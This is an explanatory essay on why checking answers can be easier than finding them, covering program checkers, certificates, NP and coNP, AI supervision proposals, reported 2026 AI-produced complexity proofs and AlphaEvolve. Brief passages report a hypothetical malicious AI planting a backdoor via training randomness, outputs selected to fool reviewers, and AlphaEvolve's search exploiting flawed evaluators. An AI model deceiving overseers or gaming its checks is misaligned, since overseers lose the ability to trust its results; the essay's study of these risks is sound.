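# Checking answers instead of trusting the reasoner: when verification is easier than generation

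## The argument for checking answers instead of trusting the reasoner

For many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. In a sudoku, the solver starts with a 9-by-9 grid that has some digits already printed, and must fill the remaining cells so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Solving a hard puzzle can take an evening. Checking a completed grid takes a few minutes, because the checker only has to go through the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirm that the printed digits are still in place. A grid that passes is correct whether it was filled in by a champion, a child who guessed or a buggy computer program.

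Since the 1980s computer scientists have used this asymmetry to get reliable results out of unreliable programs. AI researchers now use it as a reason to put AI systems to work without first showing that their reasoning is sound. The argument runs as follows:

1. Someone can state precisely what counts as a right answer.
2. Checking a proposed answer against that statement costs much less than finding the answer.
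3. The checking procedure is simple enough for people to trust.
4. Therefore people can rely on an answer that passes without trusting whatever produced it.

The conclusion applies only to answers that pass the check, and the premises don't guarantee that the untrusted party will ever deliver one. It also covers only the answer, not what else a program does to the machine it runs on while producing that answer.

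The conclusion follows only if there is a precise criterion and a checking procedure that people can trust. It does not depend on the third premise, that checking is easy, but it is of little use without it. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, point out that every problem a computer can solve has a trivial check, which is to run a correct program for the same problem and compare the two results. Anyone who already has a correct program does not need the untrusted one.

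### The terms

The *solver* is the person or program that produces an answer. The *checker*, which many authors call a verifier, is the procedure that accepts or rejects that answer. The *specification* is the precise statement of what counts as a right answer. For a sudoku, it consists of the rule about the 27 groups and the printed digits.

A checker has *soundness* if it never accepts a wrong answer. Unsound checkers are easy to write. Someone who checks the 27 groups but forgets to check the printed digits will accept any valid grid copied from another puzzle. *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms*, an MIT master's thesis (Gyurova, 2015), describes the same mistake for sorting. Given the list 1, 5, 2, a sorting program should return 1, 2, 5. Most programmers first think of checking that the output is in order, but 1, 2, 4 is in order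 too, and a hardware fault could have turned the 5 into a 4. Also checking that every number in the output occurs in the input would still let 1, 2, 2 through. A sound checker has to check that each number occurs equally often in the input and the output.

*Completeness* means that a checker accepts every right answer that comes with the supporting information the checker needs. Suppose a program sorts people by surname and two are called Smith. The Smiths can go in either order, so a checker that compares the output with one stored list will reject some right answers. Incompleteness is a milder fault than unsoundness, which lets errors through. In Gyurova's system, a rejected job runs again on a reliable machine, so rejecting a right answer only wastes time.

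The supporting information is a *certificate*: something extra that the solver supplies so that the checker can confirm the answer cheaply. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, use an example that amounts to this: can a group of people form two teams so that no two enemies end up on the same team? A bare "yes" or "no" gives the user nothing to check. The certificate for "yes" is the pair of teams. The certificate for "no" is a ring of people, odd in number, in which each person is an enemy of the next. Going round the ring the teams would have to alternate, and with an odd number the last person lands on the same team as the first, who is an enemy. The user can follow this without knowing why such a ring exists whenever the teams are impossible, or how the program found it. (Complexity theorists define the class NP by short certificates of this kind for "yes"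 answers.)

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted answer to be right: the checker, the specification, and the software and hardware the checker runs on. For the sudoku, it is the rules, the printed digits and the eyesight of the person checking. In Gyurova's system, the solver and its machine are outside the trusted base. That machine is deliberately run faster than its rated speed, where silent errors are expected, while the checker runs on a separate machine that is slower and reliable.

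Checking answers still requires trusting the checker. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that trust in a proof is only as strong as trust in whatever checked it, and that each checker needs its own checker, without end. He concludes that confidence can grow but never reach certainty. This is a good reason to keep the checker small, since a short program has fewer places for a mistake. Mathematicians have taken this furthest with the proof kernel, the small program inside a proof assistant such as Lean that checks every step of a formal proof. The regress doesn't justify trusting the solver instead, because whatever established the solver's reliability would need checking too.

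### The alternative: a trusted reasoner

The other approach is to show once that the solver is reliable and then accept everything it produces, as people do with a pocket calculator. A solver treated this way is a *trusted reasoner*.

The two main ways to earn that trust for ordinary software are testing and formal verification. Testers run the program on inputs whose correct outputs they already know. McConnell and colleagues note that this can reveal bugs but cannot show that none are left. Their example is a version of Intel's Pentium chip that divided some numbers wrongly because a lookup table was incomplete. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program is correct on every input. Strictly, the proof must also cover the compiler, the operating system and the processor, and in 2010 formal verification still could not handle complex algorithms in languages such as C++ and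 Java.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists five ways to build trust in a trained system: design choices, testing, interpretability (the study of how the model works internally), formal verification and theoretical guarantees. In practice, people often settle for a measured error rate. The mathematician John D. Cook writes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an unreliable AI solution is acceptable if checking it is far easier than producing it. Yet the consulting work he describes there consists of estimating whether a language model's error rate is low enough, which is a way of deciding whether to trust the reasoner. A low error rate is a reason to use the model, but the user still doesn't know which answers are wrong.

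Trusting a solver takes a large effort *V* to show that it is reliable before the first answer, and no more until somebody changes it. Checking takes an effort *K* to build a trustworthy checker, then a small effort *c* for every answer. Checking therefore takes less total effort for the first (*V* − *K*)/*c* answers. Kompella and Adleman add that a checker is specific to a problem rather than to a program, so it still works when a new program replaces the old one. Each new solver requires *V* again but not *K*, which matters for AI models that their makers replace several times a year.

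How small *c* is depends on the problem. Gyurova reports that on inputs of practical size, a typical solver takes about 35 times as long as the checker for sorting and about a million times as long for linear programming, the task of maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. When the checker rejects an answer, the user must get one some other way, a problem that doesn't arise when the user trusts the reasoner.

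### From program checkers to the supervision of AI

Partial checks are very old; McConnell and colleagues trace one for multiplication to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. The theory began at Berkeley, and the reasoning behind it appears in the abstract of a research grant that started there in September 1988, reproduced on Grantome. Someone writes a program to solve a general problem but runs it on only a few instances, so it is enough to prove the output correct on those instances rather than prove the program correct on all inputs. Blum and Kannan (1989) developed this idea into a theory of program checking in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*.

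Kompella and Adleman reproduce Blum's definition. A checker for a problem takes a program *P*, an input *x* and a number *k* that sets the desired confidence, and it may run *P* on other inputs of its choosing. It must satisfy two conditions:

- If *P* is right on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.
- If *P* is wrong on *x*, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.

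With *k* = 20, the chance of a mistaken verdict is below one in a million. If *P* is right on *x* but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. Kompella and Adleman also require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time *P* takes to reply.

Their example is the main operation in RSA encryption, which raises *a* to the power *b* and keeps the remainder after division by *m*. The checker uses the identity *a^b* · *a^f* = *a*^(*b*+*f*). It picks a random exponent *f*, runs the program to get *a^f* and *a*^(*b*+*f*), and tests whether the three values satisfy the identity. If the program is right for most exponents but wrong for *b*, the test will fail for most choices of *f*. The checker must first establish that the program is right for most exponents, by testing small ones directly and working upward. The fastest known method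 of computing the power takes a number of multiplications proportional to log *b*, while the checker needs a number that grows only with log log *b* and log log *m*. For an exponent of a thousand binary digits, log *b* is about 1,000 and log log *b* about 10, though constant factors reduce that advantage.

Blum and Kannan mostly took programs as they were and queried them. McConnell and colleagues want the solver to supply a certificate with every output. They also disagree with Blum about when a checker can be trusted. Blum's definition allows a checker to be arbitrarily complicated as long as it is fast, but assumes it has no errors. McConnell and colleagues think this assumption is safe only for the simplest programs.

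AI researchers took up the idea as a way to supervise systems on tasks that people cannot do themselves. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others trained agents from people's choices between short clips of the agents' behavior. The following year, Leike, Krueger and colleagues built a research program on this approach. People judge outcomes, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the predictions serve as the reward for training an agent. They explicitly assume that for many tasks evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior. One exception they name is a yes-or-no question, where giving an answer takes no effort but checking it can be as much work as settling the question. In their view, evaluation becomes easier than generation again if the user also asks for an explanation. The explanation then serves as a certificate, but without a guarantee of soundness,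 since a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation.

Christiano has since argued that verification is typically easier than generation, and that this matters for the overall picture of AI risk. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike, then at OpenAI, gave "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism. He planned to have AI systems do most of the research on aligning AI with human intentions, while people focused on evaluating that research and discarded whatever they could not rigorously evaluate. To support the claim that evaluation is easier, he cites the widespread belief that P and NP differ, and notes that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play themselves and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build.

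The everyday examples support the argument less than they seem to, because in each of them quality is easy to see. Leike gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample, since buyers have no laboratory to test them and the market is full of products that lack what the label promises. He also lists tasks that are easier to do than to check, such as signing one's name, which is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the claim that verification is easier than generation as a general rule. Leike's most serious caveat concerns answers designed to deceive. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the technique would miss it. He concedes that if suspect code seems too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than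 finding the hidden flaw.

A commenter on his earlier essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, made the related point that selecting proposals because they look promising to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. One reply was that it is very unclear how big this problem is for alignment research.

In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike proposes giving the reviewer an assistant, a second model that points to a suspect line of code and an input on which the code fails. Confirming a reported bug is much easier than finding it. But if the assistant reports no bugs, that shows the code is clean only if the assistant would have found and reported every bug. A reviewer who relies on the lack of a report is therefore adding the assistant to the trusted base. Leike calls knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem.

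### Wei's verifier's law

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, puts the asymmetry to another use: predicting what AI will learn to do. His "verifier's law" holds that a task is easier to train AI on the easier it is to verify, and he expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
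2. Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a simple pass or fail.

As evidence for his law, Wei observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. He also says that a benchmark that didn't meet them would be unlikely to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so the record is consistent with his law but is a fairly weak test of it.

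A check that is good enough for training may be too weak for trust. Training averages over many attempts, so it can tolerate a check that is sometimes wrong, but a person about to act on one answer needs a check that does not accept wrong answers. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which he says takes engineers years to build, though any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the pages load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

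Wei also points out that people can improve a task's asymmetry with work done in advance. Anyone with the answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem, and test cases with good coverage replace a tedious reading of the code. A list of famous Dutch soccer players speeds up checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but it will not contain them all. An answer key exists only where somebody has already solved the problem, and the quality of test cases depends on who chose them. Some unsolved problems can be checked without either. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one, which Google's AlphaEvolve attacked by proposing arrangements and scoring them. Anyone can measure a proposed arrangement, though the measurement does not show that no smaller hexagon exists.

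### Four questions for any check

How far the argument holds for a particular task depends on four things, which the sudoku settles easily and most other tasks do not.

1. **Is there a stated criterion for a right answer?** The sudoku has one, and two people who apply it will agree.
2. **What does a check cost compared with finding the answer?** For a hard sudoku, minutes against an evening, and the check takes no skill.
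3. **What must people still trust?** The printed puzzle, the rules and the care of whoever goes through the 27 groups.
4. **What does the check leave out?** A correct grid does not show that the puzzle has only one solution, or that the child who handed it in worked it out instead of copying it from the back of the book.

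## Satisfiability and factoring: hard to solve, easy to check

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard example in complexity theory of a problem that, like sudoku, is hard to solve but easy to check. A formula is a list of conditions, called *clauses*, on variables that can each be true or false. In the version called 3-SAT, every clause joins three *literals* with "or", as in "*a* or not *b* or *c*". A literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

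Suppose a formula has 50 variables and 200 clauses of three literals each. To check a proposed assignment, the checker looks for a true literal in each clause, which takes at most 600 look-ups. Finding a satisfying assignment by blind trial may take 2^50 attempts, or about 10^15, which would take 13 days at a billion per second.

The formula specifies what counts as a correct answer, so nobody has to agree on a criterion first. Checking an answer requires trusting only the formula, a few lines of code and the machine that runs them. The check doesn't establish whether the formula describes the right problem. If a school encodes its timetable as a formula and forgets that a teacher cannot be in two rooms at once, an assignment that satisfies the formula can still produce a timetable the school can't use.

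Blind search makes the gap between solving and checking look larger than it is in practice. A modern SAT solver sets one variable and works out which other values this forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination responsible. Solvers typically handle 50 variables in milliseconds, and engineers use them on formulas from chip design with millions of variables, though nobody can guarantee that speed for every formula.

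Factoring is also hard to do and easy to check. In February 2020 an international team factored RSA-250, a challenge number with 250 decimal digits, into two primes. The computation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two 125-digit factors, which takes a laptop a tiny fraction of a second.

### NP, defined by its checker

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a checker of this kind. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a checker *V* that takes an input *x* and a certificate *w*, runs in time polynomial in the length of *x*, and meets two conditions:

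- If the right answer for *x* is "yes", *V* accepts some certificate *w* whose length is polynomial in the length of *x*.
- If the right answer is "no", *V* accepts no certificate at all.

The first condition is completeness and the second is soundness. For 3-SAT, *x* is the formula and *w* is the assignment. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore *w* and compute the answer directly.

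Problems sometimes turn out to be easier than people thought. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Mathematicians had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it was in P.

Most researchers don't expect to find a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, because it is *NP-complete*, which means any problem in NP can be translated into a 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. Such an algorithm could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

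### From "yes" to an assignment

NP is a class of yes-or-no problems, but people usually want the assignment or the factors. Leike and colleagues worried that a bare "yes" can be as hard to check as the question is to answer. For SAT there is a way around this, because anyone who can get yes-or-no answers can use them to find a satisfying assignment.

The formula "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*)" has only two literals per clause to keep the example short, but the method is the same for longer clauses.

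1. Ask whether the formula is satisfiable. The answer is yes.
2. Set *a* to true and ask again. What remains is "*c*" and "not *b* or not *c*", and the answer is yes, so *a* stays true.
3. Set *b* to true as well. Now *c* would have to be both true and false, so the answer is no, and *b* must be false.
4. Set *c* to true. The answer is yes, and the assignment is complete.

With 50 variables this takes at most 51 questions. The user doesn't need to trust the solver that answers them, because they can check the final assignment with 600 look-ups. If the solver wrongly answers "yes" to the first question, the check will catch the error because no assignment can pass, but a wrong "no" goes undetected because it leaves no assignment to check.

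Factoring works much the same way. The yes-or-no question is whether *N* has a factor greater than 1 and no greater than *k*. Each answer halves the range in which the smallest factor can lie, so about 1,024 questions are enough for a 2,048-bit number.

### What P ≠ NP would and would not give

Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), the complexity theorist Michael Sipser compares the search for a proof to entering the wilderness without a road map. Claimed proofs appear regularly. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) reject one published in a journal, because its argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. This is the usual difficulty, because a proof has to cover every possible algorithm,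 including those that work in ways nobody has thought of.

A proof that P ≠ NP would establish that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula. This result would be limited in two ways. First, it concerns the worst case, so an algorithm could still be fast on every formula that comes up in practice and slow only on rare ones. Second, it separates polynomial from non-polynomial time, which is not the same as separating fast from slow. An algorithm that takes *n*^100 steps runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use.

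A proof that P ≠ NP would also do less for the argument about supervising AI than Leike's appeal to it suggests. Every problem in NP has a fast checker by definition. The proof would show that some of these problems are hard to solve, but not whether a task such as evaluating alignment research has a fast checker. It would, however, ensure that untrusted solvers remain useful. If P = NP, anyone able to write a fast checker could also find the answers in polynomial time, and if the algorithm for finding them were practical, there would be little reason to take answers from an untrusted solver.

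### Hard on average

Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, not just in the worst case, because a bank cannot use a code that is unbreakable for only one key in a billion. NP-completeness does not guarantee this. 3-SAT is NP-complete, but known algorithms easily solve random formulas with only two or three clauses per variable.

Cryptographers need at least a *one-way function*, a function *f* that is easy to compute but hard to undo on typical inputs. If someone picks *x* at random and publishes *f*(*x*), every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, even assuming P ≠ NP.

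Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 essay, *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, describes five worlds we might be living in. He imagines a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss by setting him problems he can't solve.

| World | What holds there | The teacher's position |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something about as useful | Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check |
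| Heuristica | Hard instances exist but are themselves hard to find | Finding a hard problem takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to produce, but there are no one-way functions | The teacher can defeat Gauss but doesn't know the answers either |
| Minicrypt | There are one-way functions but no public-key encryption | The teacher can defeat Gauss and then show the class the answer |
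| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Teacher and class can also agree on a secret aloud in front of Gauss |

A proof of P ≠ NP would leave the last four worlds possible. Online shopping depends on Cryptomania. Testing a solver on hard problems with known answers requires at least Minicrypt, because in Pessiland nobody can efficiently produce a hard problem together with its solution.

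### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP also doesn't specify how much harder solving is than checking. For that, complexity theorists have relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that for some constant *ε* > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with *n* variables in time O(2^(*εn*)). Before 2026 the best algorithms took about 1.31^*n* steps, or 2^(0.39*n*). Researchers had been lowering the number in front of *n* in the exponent for decades, and ETH amounts to the claim that it cannot come arbitrarily close to zero.

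On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this, and released a preprint, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The preprint describes an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with clauses of any fixed length, in time

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

The factor log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *εn* for every *ε*. Hours later, Anthropic published its own disproof, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which credits an internal Claude model with the discovery. Hexagon, the site that hosts the paper, labels the text as primarily AI-generated, with human understanding of "some parts".

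Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, use a small example to explain one of the two methods in the OpenAI preprint, though the preprint's sharpest bound comes from the other. Their puzzle has three on-off switches and two rules. The first rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and the second requires the same of switches 2 and 3. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, one can't count the good settings for each rule separately and multiply. If they had no switch in common, this would work, and with many switches it would take far less computation than trying every setting.

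The method gradually changes the second rule by replacing switch 2 with the blend (1 − *T*) × switch 2 + *T* × switch 3. At *T* = 0 the puzzle is unchanged. At *T* = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts with 3 and 1 good settings, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the same calculation gives the straight line 5 − 2*T*. Its value at *T* = 1 is 3 and its slope is −2, so following the line back to *T* = 0 gives the answer, 5. In a large puzzle the line becomes a polynomial of high degree, and most of the work is computing its rates of change at the points where the puzzle splits.

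#### Whether the disproof holds

OpenAI's proof has passed a formal check in Lean, but independent experts had not confirmed it by early December 2026. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, the model produced the proof on 16 October and the check finished a day later. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but still strong enough to refute ETH. Anthropic has also formalized its result in Lean. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, cited by Tamindir, expects OpenAI's proof to survive but notes that people must still check that the statement proved in Lean means the same as the paper's claim.

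Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organizing an independent review. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, told AFP he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer "who could explain their thought process". Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, from early December, describes the review but reports no verdict. It also mentions a 25 November preprint by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that gives another argument against ETH.

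Specialists differ in how they describe ETH's status. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as refuted, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to preprints that "claim to refute" it. Two separate proofs, both formalized, make it likely that ETH is false. The review still matters for the exact bound and for whether anyone understands why the algorithms work.

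#### What a disproof would change

These results change very little in practice for now. The O in the exponent hides a constant that the OpenAI preprint doesn't state. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant is 2, the general bound beats trying every assignment only beyond about 10^32 variables, and if it is 3, only beyond about 10^126. They also worked through the proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. There the guaranteed running time stays above 2^*n* until the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, and a formula that large could never be written down. For the type of method Anthropic used, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. An algorithm can run faster than its proof guarantees, though, and later researchers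 may find better ones.

The consequences for theory are larger, though opinions differ on how large. Hundreds of papers show that some problem can't be solved faster than a certain speed *if ETH is true*. Daniel Lokshtanov of UC Santa Barbara said that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Brunner and colleagues argue that most such results survive with a small loss. They rely on a weaker hypothesis from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out only algorithms that take time 2^(*L*^(1−*ε*)) on formulas of length *L*. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they don't contradict it. For example, ETH ruled out solving planar 3-SAT, a version in which the formula can be drawn without crossing lines, in time 2^o(√*n*), and the older hypothesis still rules out 2^O(*n*^(1/2−*ε*))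 for every positive *ε*.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not necessarily make every hard problem easier. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* notes that a disproof would give subexponential algorithms for problems such as finding a large set of people who are all strangers to one another. It would not obviously give them for problems whose solution must also form a connected network. The natural way to write "connected" as a formula needs about *n* log *n* variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new bound is roughly *n* √log *n* log log *n*, which is larger than *n*, so the saving is lost.

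All this narrows the presumed gap between solving and checking. With a million variables, and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent of 2 in the running time would fall from 1,000,000 to about 706,000. For an algorithm that takes *n*^3 steps, it would be about 60. The new bound is still far from polynomial, so it does not prove P = NP. It also does not prove P ≠ NP, because it is only an upper limit on the difficulty.

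Factoring also shows that a problem can stay hard even when it has a subexponential algorithm. The best known factoring method, the number field sieve, has been subexponential since the 1990s, with an exponent that grows roughly as the cube root of the number of digits. That saving is far greater than what the new algorithms offer for 3-SAT, yet 2,048-bit keys are still too large for the sieve to factor in practice. Impagliazzo says in Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?* that the ETH result does not threaten computer security, but that follow-up work could force people to strengthen their encryption.

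A month later, on 23 November, both companies claimed another result, publishing proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Suppose we give every road on a map its own symbol, multiply the symbols along each possible round trip, and add up all the products. The companies claim that no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes sums of this kind. Eurasia Review cites the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who says this leaves P versus NP open because a program that only has to decide whether one short round trip exists doesn't need to compute the whole sum. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation as stating that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Still, Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy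 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports.

### Where certificates run out

A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but no comparably short proof is known for unsatisfiable formulas in general. An assignment that fails rules out only itself, and a formula with 50 variables has 2^50 assignments. Problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs form the class coNP. SAT is in NP, but nobody knows whether it is in coNP, and most complexity theorists think it isn't.

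Claims that something is the *best* run into the same difficulty. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. According to Eurasia Review, anyone with the data could check the route by confirming that it visits every place and adding up the distances. To prove that it was the shortest, researchers had to show that no route of 855,596 units or less exists. By June 2003 they had proved that no route was shorter than 855,528 units, which left a possible saving of 69. They proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest on 20 May 2004, fourteen months after he found it, using computations equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine. The June bound was already useful, because it meant that the route was within a hundredth of one percent of the best possible.

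Factoring has short certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. To show that *N* has no factor between 2 and *k*, the solver lists all of *N*'s prime factors. The checker multiplies them, confirms that each is prime with the 2002 algorithm, and checks that they all exceed *k*. The factoring question is therefore in both NP and coNP. This is one reason to doubt that it is NP-complete, because if it were, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a short certificate too.

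For an unsatisfiable formula, the natural certificate is a refutation, a step-by-step derivation of a contradiction. In *resolution*, each step takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, removes that variable from both, and merges what is left. For example, "*A* or *x*" and "*B* or not *x*" give "*A* or *B*". The refutation is complete when a step produces an empty clause. Each step is trivial to check, but a refutation can have a great many steps.

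Armin Haken proved this in 1985 with formulas that say *n* + 1 pigeons fit into *n* holes, one to a hole. For 10 holes, the formula has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 561 clauses: 11 to give every pigeon a hole and 550 to keep any two pigeons from sharing. The pigeons obviously can't fit, but Haken showed that the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with *n*. Solvers that reason by resolution therefore become extremely slow on even quite small versions.

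Haken's result applies only to resolution. Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that the pigeonhole formulas have refutations of polynomial length if the prover may introduce new variables as abbreviations. Nobody has found a proof system in which every unsatisfiable formula has a short refutation, and none exists if NP and coNP differ. SAT solvers can write out a log of their refutation for a small separate program to check, but the log can be very large. In 2016, the log for one problem about Pythagorean triples took up about 200 terabytes. A checker that can send queries to the solver may need to read far less, which is the idea behind interactive proofs.

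### AlphaEvolve: search with an exact check

A good way to use an untrusted AI system, then, is to give it a problem where a "yes" is valuable and a "no" is not needed. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, does this. Language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs each new version and scores its output, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Most proposals are worthless, but they do no harm as long as the evaluator is sound.

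Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4 matrices. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving repeats at every level.

AlphaEvolve's method is a table of coefficients. For each of the 48 products *t*, the table gives the weights *u* for adding up the entries of the first matrix, the weights *v* for the second, and the weights *w* for adding the product to each entry of the result. The method is correct for all matrices if, for every choice of an entry *p* from the first matrix, *q* from the second and *s* from the result, the sum over *t* of *u*(*t*,*p*) · *v*(*t*,*q*) · *w*(*t*,*s*) equals 1 when the product of *p* and *q* belongs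 in *s*, and 0 otherwise. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 such equations, and the sum must be 1 in 64 of them. A computer can test them all in moments, and without rounding, because the coefficients are simple fractions and multiples of *i*. This check is a complete proof, unlike a test on a few sample matrices.

The equations do not show that 47 multiplications are too few, or that the method is faster on a real chip, where additions and moving data also take time. Nor do they show that the result is new, which requires reading the literature. Shmuel Winograd had a 48-multiplication method in 1968, and Abraham Waksman had one with 46 in 1970, but both require *ab* = *ba*. That holds for numbers but not for blocks of matrices, so these methods cannot be repeated level by level.

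In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published an equivalent method that also takes 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers. That November Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner described AlphaEvolve's work on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of them and improved it on several. But when an evaluator tested a continuous condition only at a finite number of points, or allowed for rounding errors too generously, the search tended to find "solutions" that exploited these flaws. The checker's soundness matters more here than it does for a sudoku, because a search that runs through thousands of candidates will find a weakness that one honest human attempt might never touch.

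Root.cz reports a November 2026 claim by OpenAI to have proved that the optimal exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25. This would mean that multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations for large *n*, and that no method does better. Repeating the 48-multiplication method at every level gives an exponent of about 2.79. A table of coefficients checked against 4,096 equations can't certify OpenAI's claim, because the claim covers matrices of every size and rules out every faster method. OpenAI has formalized the main claims in Lean, where the certificate is the proof itself.

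## Halting programs, random strings and trained networks: easy to produce, hard to check

NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so P ≠ NP can't show that checking is easy in general. John Wentworth made this objection in 2022, arguing that people who study P versus NP come to think verification is easier than generation because they work on problems selected for easy verification.

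His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it finishes instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose such a procedure *H* existed. We could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own text and does the opposite of what *H* predicts. If *H* outputs "halts", *D* goes into an endless loop, and if *H* outputs "runs forever", *D* stops. *H* is wrong about *D* in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

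Someone writing a halting program can pick an easy case, but a checker must handle any program it is given. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in formal grammars, the systems of rules that define programming languages. Applying the rules at random always produces a valid string, with one step for each rule applied. Deciding whether a given string is valid can take exponential time, and for the most general grammars it is undecidable. But producing strings also becomes hard when they must meet a further condition, such as expressing a particular meaning. Some of Wentworth's commenters objected to his example on similar grounds. They argued that solving a 3-SAT formula means answering somebody else's question, whereas writing a halting program means choosing a question whose answer one already knows.

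### Random strings

A string of bits is called *incompressible* here if no program more than 20 bits shorter than the string prints it. Tossing a coin 1,000 times and writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails almost always produces such a string, but almost none of these strings can be proved incompressible. A program more than 20 bits shorter than the string would have at most 979 bits, and there are only 2^980 − 1 programs that short. Each prints at most one string, so they cover fewer than 2^980 of the 2^1000 possible strings, which is fewer than one in a million.

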